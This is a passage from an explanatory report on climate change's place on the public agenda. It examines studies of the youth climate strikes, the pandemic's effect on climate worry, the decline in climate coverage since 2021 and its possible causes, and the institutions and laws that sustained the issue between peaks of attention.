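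They also ran placebo tests, checking whether protests seemed to affect worries that they should not affect. Eight of the nine worries showed no significant change, but concern about crime rose by 1.1 points, nearly as much as concern about the climate. This may be chance, or news of people breaking the law may have made respondents think about crime. They also found no effect for dates on which no protest had happened, which is reassuring.

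### Strikes and Green votes

*The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2022) examines whether adults voted differently in places where more young people went on strike. Crowd figures are patchy and don't show where protesters live, so the researchers combined a list of 3,906 protests in 2019 with mobile phone data on journeys within and between German counties. If many more people than usual travelled from a county to places with a protest that day, they counted the extra journeys as participation by that county.

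They then compared the Green Party's results in European, state and federal elections from May 2019 to September 2021 with its results in the previous election of the same kind. In counties with participation one standard deviation higher, the Green share rose by an extra 0.76 percentage points. The party had averaged 15.4%, so this meant about 5% more votes. The extra votes came mainly from people who switched from other large parties, and turnout barely changed.

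Areas that favor the Greens probably produce more young strikers, so strike participation may only show where Green support was growing anyway. Comparing changes in the vote removes fixed differences between counties, and Green support had not been growing faster in the high-participation counties before 2019. But support in a university town, for example, could still have grown in 2019 for reasons unrelated to the strikes.

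Fabel and colleagues dealt with this by using rainfall. If two similar counties were dry and soaked respectively on the morning of 15 March 2019, fewer pupils would turn out in the wet county, and fewer would get involved later. If the Greens then gained less there, the strikes would be a likely reason, because one wet morning shouldn't otherwise affect an election months later. The rainfall test supports the main result but doesn't settle it. It put the gain at 0.43 points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 0.85. A more standard version of the calculation gave a much larger estimate, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant.

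The figures for parents are more persuasive. In a survey of over 76,000 people, adults who lived with children under 18 were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens where strike participation was higher. Adults without children showed no such relationship. If these areas had been shifting toward the Greens anyway, both groups should have shifted. Children who went on strike may have persuaded their parents, although parents may also have had more reason to listen to the message from any source.

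Like Jacobsen's study of Al Gore's film, this method misses any effect that spread nationwide through the news. The Greens nearly doubled their share in the European election of May 2019, from 10.7% to 20.5%, but local differences of less than a point can't show how much of that rise the strikes caused.

### Did the strikes create the attention?

Much of the worry about climate change predated the 2019 strikes. Franziska Holz of the research institute DIW Berlin reported in 2026 that climate concern in Germany had been growing since 2013. In the United States, the share of people who worried a great deal about climate change was only one percentage point higher in March 2020, after the largest climate protests in history, than in March 2017.

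The priority people gave to the environment did change, at least in Germany. Between 2000 and 2018, only around 4% of Germans named it as one of the country's most pressing problems. Over the course of 2019, according to Fabel and colleagues, the share rose from about 10% to almost 60%. Concern had been growing since 2013, but too slowly to suggest a jump that large.

In Germany, the strikes coincided with a record Central European heatwave in June 2019 and a European election campaign that gave politicians a reason to talk about the climate. But Germans had lived through hot summers and elections before without making the environment their top priority. Lochner, Stechemesser and Wenz (2024), in *Climate summits and protests have a strong impact on climate change media coverage in Germany*, also found that protests did a lot to raise coverage there. The likeliest explanation is that most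 Germans were already concerned about the climate, and that the strikes, helped by the weather and the election, made it a higher priority for them.

The marches before the Paris summit took place in more than 175 countries, but no surge in attention comparable to the one in 2019 followed. Sisco and colleagues suggest that people had become more receptive by 2019 because of other factors, such as extreme weather and better knowledge of climate change.

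The strikes were one of several influences on American press coverage of climate change. Grist dates the increase in coverage to around 2019 and credits the strikes, the campaign by Covering Climate Now, and the Green New Deal, a plan for public spending on clean energy and jobs that left-wing Democrats promoted before the 2020 election. These all happened within about a year, and no study has separated their effects.

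### What was new about the strikes

Fridays for Future kept repeating its protests, which is the simplest way to keep people's attention if each event holds it for about a week. In 2019 it held four global strikes, in March, May, September and November, and smaller protests in between, so Germany had a climate protest on 186 different days that year. Earlier events were harder to repeat. Senator Wirth's staff could schedule the 1988 hearing for summer but could not control whether there would be a drought, and Gore's film could open only once.

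The strikers also differed from earlier messengers such as Hansen, a government scientist, and Gore, a former vice president. Most strikers were too young to vote and would live with the effects of climate change for longest. They were skipping school, which adults could argue about without knowing any climate science. When British pupils first went on strike in large numbers in February 2019, Theresa May's office complained that they were wasting lesson time, which gave journalists a conflict between a prime minister and schoolchildren to report.

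The strikes were also more widespread than earlier events. Hansen spoke in one room in Washington, and Gore's film had a measurable effect only near the cinemas that showed it. In 2019, 93% of German counties had at least one climate protest, so even a small newspaper could cover one involving local people. When participation in an area was one standard deviation higher, local papers published about 9% more climate articles the next day. Over all of 2019, papers in areas with that much more participation added 22% more climate articles than the average paper did.

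### What became of the strikes

The pandemic stopped mass gatherings in early 2020. Harvard's Ash Center noted that environmental protest in the United States had no large peak that year, and suggested that the protests over the police killing of George Floyd had also drawn young activists to a different cause. When the strikes returned in September 2021, hundreds of thousands of people took part in about 100 countries, according to Oil Change International's *Global climate strike builds pressure on politicians to act at COP26* (2021). This was a small fraction of the 2019 turnout, yet world coverage reached its highest level on record that autumn, so coverage can evidently peak without mass strikes.

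*Seeking attention, provoking reactance* (Bitschnau, 2024) describes how more radical groups then took over. Many of them preferred small acts of civil disobedience to big rallies. The best known in Germany was Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads and covered public buildings and monuments in orange paint. Its typical protest in 2022 and 2023 involved about ten people.

Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, compared opinion in cities before and after these protests with opinion in cities that had none. He found no significant effect on worry about the climate or on support for the Greens. But he had only 29 usable protests, and his estimate for worry is compatible with a fall of about 6 points or a rise of about 12, or anything in between. The study could not have detected an effect as small as the one Brehm and Gruhl found.

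Streyczek also found that concern and Green support rose a day or two *before* the protests, mainly among people who follow the news every day. Last Generation rarely announced its protests, so people are unlikely to have been reacting to advance notice. He thinks climate news prompted both the change in opinion and the protests. This is a reason for caution about Brehm and Gruhl's earlier German study, whose estimate grew when they left out the days just before each protest. They attribute this to people hearing about the protests beforehand, but it would also happen if other news had already started to raise concern.

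Fridays for Future still organises strikes and times them for political events. It called the latest German strike for 13 November 2026, in the middle of the UN summit in Antalya (*Auf die Straße am 13.11.!*, 2026). About 3,000 people came in Hamburg, fewer than in earlier years (Böhm, *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, 2026), and hundreds took part across the whole state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rhein-Zeitung, *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz*, 2026). In Stuttgart the movement now competes for young protesters with a new group, "Gen Z regelt" (roughly, "Gen Z will sort it out"), which planned its own demonstration there for the following day (Stuttgarter Nachrichten, *Fridays for Future in Stuttgart*, 2026).

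Large climate marches still take place. The campaign group We Don't Have Time's *The Loud Majority* (2026) lists six with at least 10,000 people between March and August 2026, including one in Hamburg that drew 15,000 in April. The biggest, in Stockholm in August, drew more than 50,000 by the organisers' count, after a coalition of over 280 organisations brought its members. Tens of thousands marched in Brussels in October after a summer of record heat, according to Digital Journal's *Tens of thousands urge climate action at Brussels demo* (2026). Five days later, about 10,000 people joined a Fridays for Future strike in Vienna, according to the organisers' count in News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026). A hot summer and a broad coalition can still draw large crowds, but no climate protest since 2019 has come close to the worldwide turnout of September that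 year.

The strikes' effect on German priorities has partly worn off too. IÖW's *Environmental awareness in Germany 2024* found that most Germans still considered protecting the environment and climate important, but less so than in 2022, and that many thought health care, education and the economy were more urgent.

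## Why has coverage fallen since 2021 while worry has held up?

COVID-19 was a good test of the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. The 2008 recession had been a poor one because it coincided with a fight over climate policy. The pandemic spread within weeks, frightened people in almost every country and had nothing to do with the price of energy. If worry is limited, people should have become noticeably less worried about the climate in 2020.

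### What the pandemic displaced

In April 2019, 2,777 people in the United Kingdom answered an online survey about climate change. In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 1,858 of them answered the same questions again (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*).

Their views had hardly changed. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not differ significantly. On the fourth, how serious it was for "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

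But people talked about climate change much less. Evensen and colleagues also searched nearly 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year before March 2020 and in 0.064% from then until August.

The panel is good evidence against a large drop in concern, though other events in the 14 months between the surveys could have hidden one. The Extinction Rebellion blockades, the September school strikes and Australia's wildfires may have raised concern before the pandemic lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues checked for this and found that having heard of these events was not associated with a change in people's views. Their questions also asked how serious people thought the problem was, which isn't quite the same as asking how worried they felt.

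In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023), Sisco and colleagues did ask people about worry, in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The result was the same in a large sample of Americans followed over time. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, only partly because some people saw them as related. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

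Attention can fall while worry holds up because attention takes time and worry, as pollsters measure it, does not. A nurse in Milan in March 2020 might have read about ventilators on her breaks, slept when she got home, and gone weeks without opening an article about glaciers. If a pollster had asked whether climate change worried her, she could still have truthfully answered "a great deal".

Worry about the climate did fall in the years after 2008. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has since become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so a new threat no longer pushes it out. Alternatively, the earlier fall may have had more to do with what politicians were saying than with any limit on how much people worry. We can't tell from the pandemic studies which explanation is right.

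### The Glasgow peak and the decline

The pandemic also delayed the Glasgow summit from 2020 to November 2021. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, Chris Mooney suspects that this left journalists with a lot of pent-up energy for the subject. The new American president, Joe Biden, had made climate change a priority and went to the summit. The *New York Times* published 646 articles mentioning climate change in October 2021, according to Grist. World coverage that year was the highest MeCCO has recorded.

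Coverage fell slowly at first. MeCCO ranks 2022 and 2023 second and third for coverage, behind the 2021 peak and ahead of 2019, the year of the big school strikes. Then 2024 came seventh and 2025 came tenth, with 14% less coverage than in 2024 and 38% less than in 2021. This implies that coverage in 2024 was already about 28% below 2021, so nearly three-quarters of the decline came before 2025.

Coverage kept falling in 2026. MeCCO found that it was 25% lower in the first eight months than in the same months of 2025. If coverage for the whole year fell by the same percentage, it would be less than half that of 2021.

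Any decline looks worse when measured from a record year, as Mike Schäfer told Mooney in 2025. He added that coverage was still above its level before 2020, but the full-year total for 2025 turned out to be lower than in 2007, 2008, 2009 or 2019.

Summits no longer raise coverage as much either. During the COP in Brazil in November 2025, world coverage rose 23% from the month before but was 24% lower than in November 2024, according to MeCCO's *Moral failure and deadly negligence* (2025). The five leading American newspapers published 362 climate articles that month, fewer than in any other month of 2025 except May. The Trump administration sent no delegation, which gave American reporters less to write about.

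### Is it only that newspapers are shrinking?

MeCCO's raw counts would fall if newspapers simply published less, but the share of news items mentioning climate change has fallen too. FAIR, an American media watchdog, used Media Cloud, a database of online news, to search 248 American outlets for the phrase "climate change". Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the phrase appeared in 2.4% of news items in 2021 and 1.3% in 2025, a fall of nearly half. The monthly share peaked at 3.4% in October 2021, just before the Glasgow climate summit, and reached its lowest point, just under 1%, in January 2026.

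So the American decline is real, and not just a result of outlets publishing less.

Coverage fell later in the United States. The American share averaged 2.2% from January 2021 to November 2024, then 1.2% from December 2024, the month after Donald Trump's re-election, to March 2026. Most of the fall in MeCCO's world count came before then. The comparison is rough, because MeCCO counts newspaper articles and the American series measures a share of online news. But there seem to have been two declines, a gradual one in much of the world after Glasgow and a steep one in the United States after the election. The distinction matters because several of the proposed causes could explain only the American decline.

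Coverage also fell on American television. The watchdog group Media Matters found that ABC, CBS and NBC gave climate change 35% less airtime in 2025 than in 2024, compared with a 14% fall in newspaper coverage worldwide.

### Worry did not follow

The share of Gallup respondents who worry a "great deal" was 44% in March 2026, two points below its 2020 record. It fell below 40% only once in the past decade, to 39% in 2023, when coverage was the third-highest on record.

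Other surveys found similar results. In April 2026, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found that 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29% who were very worried. The total was slightly higher than in its autumn 2008 survey. In Europe, 85% of respondents to a 2025 Eurobarometer poll considered climate change a serious problem, according to *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* (Kulikova and Boykoff, 2026). The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025*, which covers eight countries, describes "stagnation" in people's views and their engagement with climate information.

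Some figures did fall. The share of Americans who expect global warming to threaten them or their way of life fell from 48% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, according to Gallup, though a change that small could be chance. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is also widening, which the national averages don't show.

The clearest declines are in how often people hear and talk about global warming. In 2022, 35% of Americans told Yale researchers they heard about it in the media at least once a week. By late 2025, only 17% did. Nearly seven in ten now say they rarely or never discuss it with family and friends. They last outnumbered those who do discuss it by this much in 2016.

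| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| World newspaper articles (MeCCO, 2021 = 100) | 100 in 2021 | 62 in 2025 |
| US online news items containing "climate change" (Truthdig) | 2.4% in 2021 | 1.3% in 2025 |
| Americans who hear about global warming in the media at least monthly (Yale) | 57% at the 2021–22 peak | 39% in April 2026 |
| Americans who hear people they know talk about it at least monthly (Yale) | 25% at the 2021–22 peak | 17% in April 2026 |
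| Americans who worry a great deal (Gallup) | 46% in 2020 | 44% in March 2026 |

The period since 2021 provides the most serious evidence yet against Mazur's quantity of coverage theory. Coverage has been falling for more than four years and people have noticed hearing less about climate change, but they are about as worried as before. This change has lasted longer than the brief spike of 1997.

One defence of the theory is that coverage matters most when people are first learning about a problem. By 2021 most Americans had heard plenty about climate change, and they don't forget it when coverage falls. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale programme, told Grist that the subject had not been "wiped out of their memory banks". If this defence is right, the effect of less coverage should appear first among teenagers, who would be learning about climate change now, and would take years to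 show up in national averages.

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 44% of Americans said the news generally underestimates the seriousness of global warming, up from 38% a year earlier and the highest share Gallup has measured. The share who said the news exaggerates it fell from 41% to 32%. People may have noticed the drop in coverage, though Gallup suggests they were reacting to the Trump administration's reversal of climate policy.

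### Priority did fall

Grist reports that climate change has fallen to 24th out of 25 voting issues in the Yale data, though it came 17th when voters had to pick a single issue. Leiserowitz says the number of people who are worried and want action "hasn't really budged", but that other issues have overtaken climate change. For liberal Democrats, these include the protection of democracy, the treatment of immigrants and the disruption of government services.

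Agenda setting would predict something like this. News coverage may have little effect on whether people find a problem worrying, but more on whether they think of it when comparing problems. Climate change could also have fallen in priority without a drop in coverage, because voters who are alarmed about immigration raids will rank that issue higher. The Yale ranking can't distinguish between these explanations.

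### Competing news

A big enough story can push climate change out of the news. In June 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, the five leading American newspapers published 297 articles mentioning it, fewer than in any month of 2025. Max Boykoff of MeCCO told CU Boulder Today that the Trump administration had flooded the news with stories on many subjects at once.

The decline in coverage began before the war with Iran, which is a popular explanation for the low coverage of 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, but world coverage in January was already 42% below the previous January, according to MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026). Part of that drop reflects unusually high coverage in January 2025, when the Los Angeles fires and Trump's return to office were in the news. In March 2026 the terms "Iran" and "war" accounted for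 10.5% of American online news, yet the share of items mentioning climate change was slightly higher than in January.

The war may well have slowed the recovery. MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reports that climate coverage in May, when the war still dominated political coverage, was 28% below the previous May. The war also drove up oil and gas prices, which gave reporters an obvious reason to mention climate change, but few did. Truthdig reports that only 219 of 5,012 American stories in March that mentioned Iran and fuel prices also mentioned renewable energy or climate change.

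Earlier wars raise a similar difficulty. Rogelio Fernández Reyes of the MeCCO team thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a turning point in Europe because it made energy security the priority. That is plausible for European politics, but 2022 was the second-highest year for coverage worldwide. He also attributes the drop in coverage in Middle Eastern newspapers to the war in Gaza. This is more convincing, because the war was local and dominated the news there for a long time.

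The pandemic therefore provides good evidence that competing news reduces climate coverage, but it is harder to show that any particular story caused the decline after 2021.

### Politicians and political pressure

The timing is the best evidence that politics reduced American coverage. The share of stories about climate fell by almost half after Trump's re-election, and coverage fell more in the United States than elsewhere. Trump calls climate change a "con job", businesses stopped advertising their climate pledges, and many Democrats in Congress stopped using the phrase "climate change". Much of the coverage in earlier peaks followed political events, so reporters who take their subjects from politicians would now have less to report about climate.

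Another version of this explanation is that news organisations cover climate change less because they fear the Trump administration. The administration has cut funding for public broadcasters and threatened the licences of networks whose coverage Trump dislikes. It also approved the merger of CBS's parent company, Paramount, with Skydance Media in 2025, and CBS laid off most of its climate team later that year. Allison Fisher of Media Matters told Grist that media owners are increasingly afraid of the administration.

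This is possible, but the evidence is circumstantial. CBS cut many other jobs at the same time, and a network that wanted to save money would have done much the same. Internal emails or testimony from editors who dropped climate stories under pressure would be much better evidence.

Neither version explains why coverage fell worldwide between the Glasgow peak in 2021 and the end of 2024, while Biden was president. Politics may have played a part in other countries too. James Painter of the Reuters Institute told Mooney that "the news agenda" was the main reason for the drop in Britain, and that the government was paying less attention to climate change because the subject had become so contested.

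### Newsroom cuts

The cuts themselves are well documented, and Nieman Reports lists the main ones:

- **CBS News** lost 100 employees in late 2025, including most of its climate team. It laid off its last climate reporter in April 2026.
- **The Washington Post** laid off almost half its newsroom in February 2026. The 14 climate journalists who lost their jobs made up 74% of the climate desk.
- **NPR**, the American public radio network, cut 28 positions in May 2026, two of them on the climate team, and moved the remaining eight climate journalists to its national desk.

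Cuts like those at the *Post* could reduce climate's share of the news as well as the number of climate articles, because the climate desk lost a larger proportion of its staff than the newsroom as a whole. Specialist reporters are also more likely than others to connect a heatwave to climate change. Nieman Reports argues that the number of specialist reporters is a better sign of the health of climate journalism than the number of articles.

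But the cuts to climate desks came too late to have started the decline. The Associated Press, NPR and the *Post* were all expanding their climate teams in 2022. World coverage fell over the next two years anyway, and the largest American cuts came after most of the decline. They can help explain coverage in 2026 and may make a recovery harder. Managers may also have made some of the cuts because they already thought the subject mattered less.

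### Are audiences tired of the subject?

Boykoff has suggested that editors may sense readers are tired of climate change. This is conjecture, and even if editors do think so, they could be wrong about their readers.

The most detailed evidence comes from Covering Climate Now, which campaigns for more and better climate journalism and so has a stake in the answer. The journalists Mark Hertsgaard and Kyle Pope co-founded it in 2019. Its first project was a week of coverage before the New York climate summit that September, and 170 outlets had signed up when BusinessGreen's *Covering Climate Now* reported on it. In early 2026 Hertsgaard spoke to more than 30 climate journalists on several continents about why coverage had fallen.

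Covering Climate Now's *A Burning House, A Quiet Media, A Silenced Majority* (2026) attributes the fall in coverage to competing news, staff cuts and the silence of political leaders. It argues that audiences are still interested. The BBC's climate editor described "huge audiences" for recent stories about wind turbines and heat pumps, and ratings rose at France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, after it added climate information to its evening weather forecast.

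The same interviews contain some evidence of fatigue. A reporter at a large international outlet said that "nobody was reading" its stories about new scientific studies, so it had almost stopped running them. That suggests people are tired of this kind of climate story. The successes are also individual examples that journalists chose to mention. A fairer test would compare how many people read the average climate article in 2021 and in 2025, relative to other news in the same outlet.

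Survey questions about interest don't settle the matter. Between 66% and 76% of Americans told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication that they were at least "a little" interested in various kinds of climate story, but people can be a little interested in a story and still not click on it.

The paper also lists the *New York Times* among the outlets that still cover climate change robustly. Grist's count for the newspaper fell 66%, from 646 articles in October 2021 to 221 in January 2026. Comparing the busiest month with a quiet one exaggerates the decline, but it shows that a newspaper can have a strong climate desk even as its keyword count falls.

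### Changed vocabulary and the 2022 climate law

Journalists might be writing about climate change as much as ever, but in different words. Lucy McAllister, who works on the MeCCO data, wondered whether reporters in the Biden years had written about clean energy and environmental justice without mentioning climate change. Painter made a similar point about "net zero" in Britain.

Media Cloud data provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If reporters had replaced "climate change" with stronger language, "climate crisis" should have become more common, but it fell from 0.4% of American news items in 2021 to 0.1% in early 2026. The stories about Iran and fuel prices are further evidence, since so few mentioned even renewable energy. Reporters may still have switched to "net zero" and similar terms, especially in Britain, but the change in wording would have to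 be enormous to account for the whole decline.

The 2022 American climate law is the most speculative of the proposed causes. Grist suggests that its passage "perhaps" reduced the sense of urgency. The idea has some support, because coverage in earlier periods tended to fall once politicians had made a decision or given up on one. But world coverage in 2023, the first full year after Biden signed the law, was the third highest on record. And if the law's passage had reduced American coverage, its repeal should have revived that coverage, which instead kept falling.

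### The summer of 2026

The summer of 2026 tested whether extreme weather could bring the attention back. Western Europe had its hottest June and July on record, wildfires spread through France and Spain, and drought left some major rivers with about a third of their usual water. By late August, *El País* was reporting that the heat had killed about 25,000 Europeans. Worldwide, it was the hottest August ever measured.

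World coverage rose 19% from June to July 2026 but was still 9% below July 2025, according to MeCCO's *Uncharted territory* (2026). In August the gap from a year earlier narrowed to 2%. The comparison is with another hot summer, when a heatwave killed more than 24,000 people in Europe. Even so, record heat only brought coverage back to roughly the level of 2025, which ranks tenth for coverage.

Coverage recovered most where the disasters happened. In MeCCO's European group, coverage was 34% lower than a year earlier in May, but 8% higher in July and 33% higher in August. In July, coverage was still 17% lower than a year earlier in North America, 13% lower in Asia and 32% lower in Africa.

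That difference between regions is fairly good evidence that the heat mattered, because a worldwide change in newsroom habits would not have raised coverage so much more in Europe. It also fits the earlier German finding about the Elbe flood. But extreme weather in a newspaper's own region does not always raise coverage much. North America also had a deadly heatwave that July, along with wildfire smoke over its largest cities, and coverage there stayed well below the previous year's. Britain was in its third heatwave of the year, but coverage there was only 2% higher than in July 2025. World coverage had also begun to rise in April, before the worst of the heat, so the weather was probably not the only cause.

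Major events don't necessarily raise climate coverage for long. The Los Angeles fires and Trump's inauguration raised North American coverage by 74% in January 2025, making it the region's fourth-busiest January since 2004, but the following month was only the ninth-busiest February.

The next test of whether the summer's attention lasted is the COP in Antalya in November 2026. BusinessGreen reported that a dispute over fossil fuels had pushed the talks into overtime. If interest had revived, coverage should have risen by more than the 23% it rose for the Brazilian summit, and coverage in American newspapers should have spiked again.

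More extreme weather is likely. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures, was developing in 2026, and many scientists expect 2027 to be the hottest year on record. The climate writer Bill McKibben told the Columbia Journalism Review's *How should we cover the climate story?* (2026) that he had "no doubt" climate coverage would be at the forefront within a year. He may be right about the months when disasters happen. Coverage would probably fall again afterwards, judging by 2025 and 2026, unless politicians also had decisions to make because of the weather.

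## What kept climate change on the agenda between peaks?

Climate coverage has fallen after every peak, but coverage of an issue can fall a long way and still end up higher than it was before the peak. An issue is durable if coverage, concern and policy stay above their earlier levels between peaks. To judge how durable climate change has been as an issue, we have to compare the troughs with each other.

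### Did the floor rise?

Climate change stayed on the agenda of the world's newspapers between peaks, at least until 2025. In MeCCO's series, coverage was lower in 2020 and 2025 than in the years just before each, but newspapers still published more about climate change in both years than in any year of the long slump after Copenhagen.

That higher floor now looks shaky. In December 2025, European coverage fell to its lowest level since August 2016 and North American coverage to its lowest since February 2018. Worldwide, the month ranked 17th for coverage among the 22 Decembers since 2004, behind at least three from the slump of 2010 to 2017. The comparison favors some earlier years because their summits ran into December, but coverage in 2026 has been lower still.

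American newspapers cut their climate coverage sharply after the Copenhagen summit. Five leading papers published more than 450 climate articles in December 2009, but by early 2010 they were back at the level of late 2005, according to Climate Central. The sociologist Robert Brulle thought the cycle of media interest had "run its course", and it took most of a decade to become clear that he was wrong. The same five papers published 277 articles in August 2017, an unremarkable month, and a record 797 in September 2019, as Common Dreams (2020) reports from MeCCO's data. Even in June 2020, one of the lowest months of the pandemic slump, they published 297, slightly more than in August 2017.

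These are raw counts. Lee, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2026), in *From Silence to Whisper*, measured climate's share of coverage instead, using language models to sort nearly 6.5 million articles that four of those newspapers and CNN published between 1984 and 2025. An algorithm detected two lasting shifts in the average share, both upward, in November 2006 and January 2021, and no lasting drop after Copenhagen. The study's figure of 0.55% for climate's share of the news is an average over all 40 years, so it hides both shifts. However, a few tall spikes can raise an average even if coverage in the quiet months doesn't increase. Coverage has also been declining since 2023, and a lasting drop may show up once there are more data.

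In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worry a great deal about climate change was about the same at its low points in 2004 (26%) and 2011 (25%), then 14 points higher at its low point in 2023 (39%). Issue priority is close to zero, with about 1% of Americans naming the environment as the country's top problem.

The level that attention falls to between peaks rose late. Americans' worry about climate change recovered by 2017, and newspaper coverage recovered over the next two years. This timing is hard to explain by institutions from the early 1990s, because they already existed during the earlier troughs.

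### Reports and summits on a schedule

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to eight years, and the members of the UN climate convention have held a COP every year since 1995, apart from 2020. Both go ahead regardless of public interest. Even in the quietest year, editors know months ahead that thousands of negotiators and several presidents will meet in one city in November to negotiate.

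The summits clearly bring coverage back, and more reliably than IPCC reports do. Lee and colleagues found that American coverage jumped on the day a summit opened and subsided over the next 30 days. This is better evidence of cause than we have for protests, because governments set summit dates long in advance, so a burst of news can't have caused the summit. The finding is also consistent with Schäfer and colleagues' research on Australia, Germany and India. Summits seem to raise coverage most near the host country. African and Latin American coverage reached its record during the 2022 summit in Egypt, and Latin American coverage rose by nearly 48% in the month of the Brazilian summit, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory.

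But coverage also falls predictably after each summit. In December 2025, the month after the summit in Brazil, it fell in every region, by 17% in the Middle East and by 61% in Latin America (MeCCO (2025) has the full list). An annual event that gets a few weeks of heavy coverage keeps an issue from disappearing, but does little to sustain attention during the rest of the year.

Some UN climate summits (COPs) got little attention in the American press, including those in Berlin in 1995 and Brazil in 2025. Lee and colleagues found that later COPs raised coverage more than early ones did. Regular summits probably help sustain coverage by giving newsrooms that already take climate change seriously a reason to return to it.

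### Agencies that outlived the alarm

Anthony Downs expected agencies founded at the height of public interest to survive its decline. The climate issue benefited from agencies founded over other environmental problems. Around the first Earth Day in 1970, Americans were alarmed about filthy rivers and city smog, and the government responded by creating the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Hardly anyone was thinking about carbon dioxide then. Yet, as the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026) recounts, a NOAA unit went on to build some of the most important computer models of the climate, and the EPA warned in 1983 of a catastrophic rise in temperature.

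Research funding similarly rose and did not fall back. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, fear of falling behind helped push American spending on weather research up sixfold in a decade. Spending then levelled off, barely keeping ahead of inflation for 20 years. Climate modelling had its own line in the budget of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, so the work continued whether or not newspapers covered it. Without that work, Hansen and his colleagues would have had much less to tell the Senate in 1988.

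### The UK Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 was meant to make a commitment outlast the public mood that produced it. The campaign group Friends of the Earth pressed for it, and David Cameron, then the Conservative opposition leader, took up the cause. The Labour government published its own draft bill in March 2007, during the surge in coverage. Cameron wanted independent experts rather than ministers to set the legal targets, but ministers kept that power, according to Carbon Brief. The bill passed after long negotiations, with only a handful of votes against.

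The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 was the first law of its kind in any country (Gransaull, Rhodes and Fairbrother, 2023). It originally set a target of cutting emissions by 80% from their 1990 level by 2050, which Parliament raised to net zero in 2019. To meet the target, the government must set five-year limits on the country's total emissions, called carbon budgets. It sets each one about 12 years ahead, after advice from an expert body, the Climate Change Committee. In 2011, for example, ministers set the limit for 2023 to 2027, and four more prime ministers took office before that period began.

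The Act's enforcement is weaker than the word "binding" suggests. The committee can only advise, and a government that falls behind has to explain itself to Parliament. In 2016 ClientEarth's *Mind the gap* criticised ministers for going five years without adopting enough policies to meet the 2023–2027 budget. Campaigners can also go to court, and in 2022 and 2024 judges ruled that the government's plans for meeting its budgets were unlawful. But a court can only order ministers to write a better plan.

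In *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act* (2013), the British political scientist Matthew Lockwood argued that making the Act law did not guarantee lasting political support for it. He thought the issue-attention cycle of the mid-2000s helped explain why the Act passed. Some supporters had assumed that a worried public would then hold governments to it, but Lockwood saw little sign of this, because voters cared more about other things, above all energy bills.

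"Politics always trumps law", Lockwood wrote in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* in March 2013. He looked instead for policy feedback, in which a law creates its own defenders by giving them jobs, profits or a role they want to keep. He found some such defenders among businesses, but not enough for the Act to withstand a fight between the parties. Such a fight was already starting. Ministers had argued fiercely over the 2023–2027 carbon budget, and the *Daily Telegraph* called for the Act's repeal that March.

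For ten years he looked too pessimistic. The Climate Change Act survived the whole slump in attention, under a governing party in which a third of MPs, according to a July 2008 survey, were not convinced that humans were changing the climate. Other countries copied it. In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it. The right-wing party Reform UK had already said it would scrap the net zero target, and the two parties together were polling at 48%.

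In *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), Lockwood thinks that agreement between the parties kept the UK's Climate Change Act in place, rather than the Act keeping the parties in agreement, as its admirers had claimed. The timing supports his view, since the consensus broke down in 2023 without any change to the law's text. But the Act probably did offer some protection during the slump in attention. Repealing it would have taken parliamentary time and forced the government to admit openly that it was changing course, so a government with many sceptics among its own MPs found it easier to leave the law alone.

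Individual policies had less protection than the Act. In 2012, 100 Conservative MPs wrote to Cameron demanding an end to the programme for onshore wind farms, and the programme ended in 2016. Party leaders continued to support the Act, but the measures needed to meet its target were cut or never written.

### Lawmaking in the slump

Governments passed more climate laws during the slump in attention than before it. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) uses the Climate Change Laws of the World database, which counts acts of parliament and executive orders of similar weight. There were 145 such laws worldwide at the end of 1999. Governments added more than 120 every year from 2009 to 2013, or more than 600 in five years. By 2020 there were 1,800, and every country had at least one.

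Other counts use narrower definitions but rise just as steeply. The sustainability news site edie reports that the countries in one survey had 54 climate laws and policies in 1997, and that the total doubled about every five years. Inter Press Service's *Global Study Finds “Impressive” Wave of Climate Legislation* (2014) reports that a review of 66 countries had found nearly 500 by February 2014.

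All this looks like a serious objection to the idea that policy needs public attention. Coverage was low from 2010, yet parliaments were passing more climate laws than ever. The growth in new laws slowed just before attention recovered, a change that GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times* dates to 2015.

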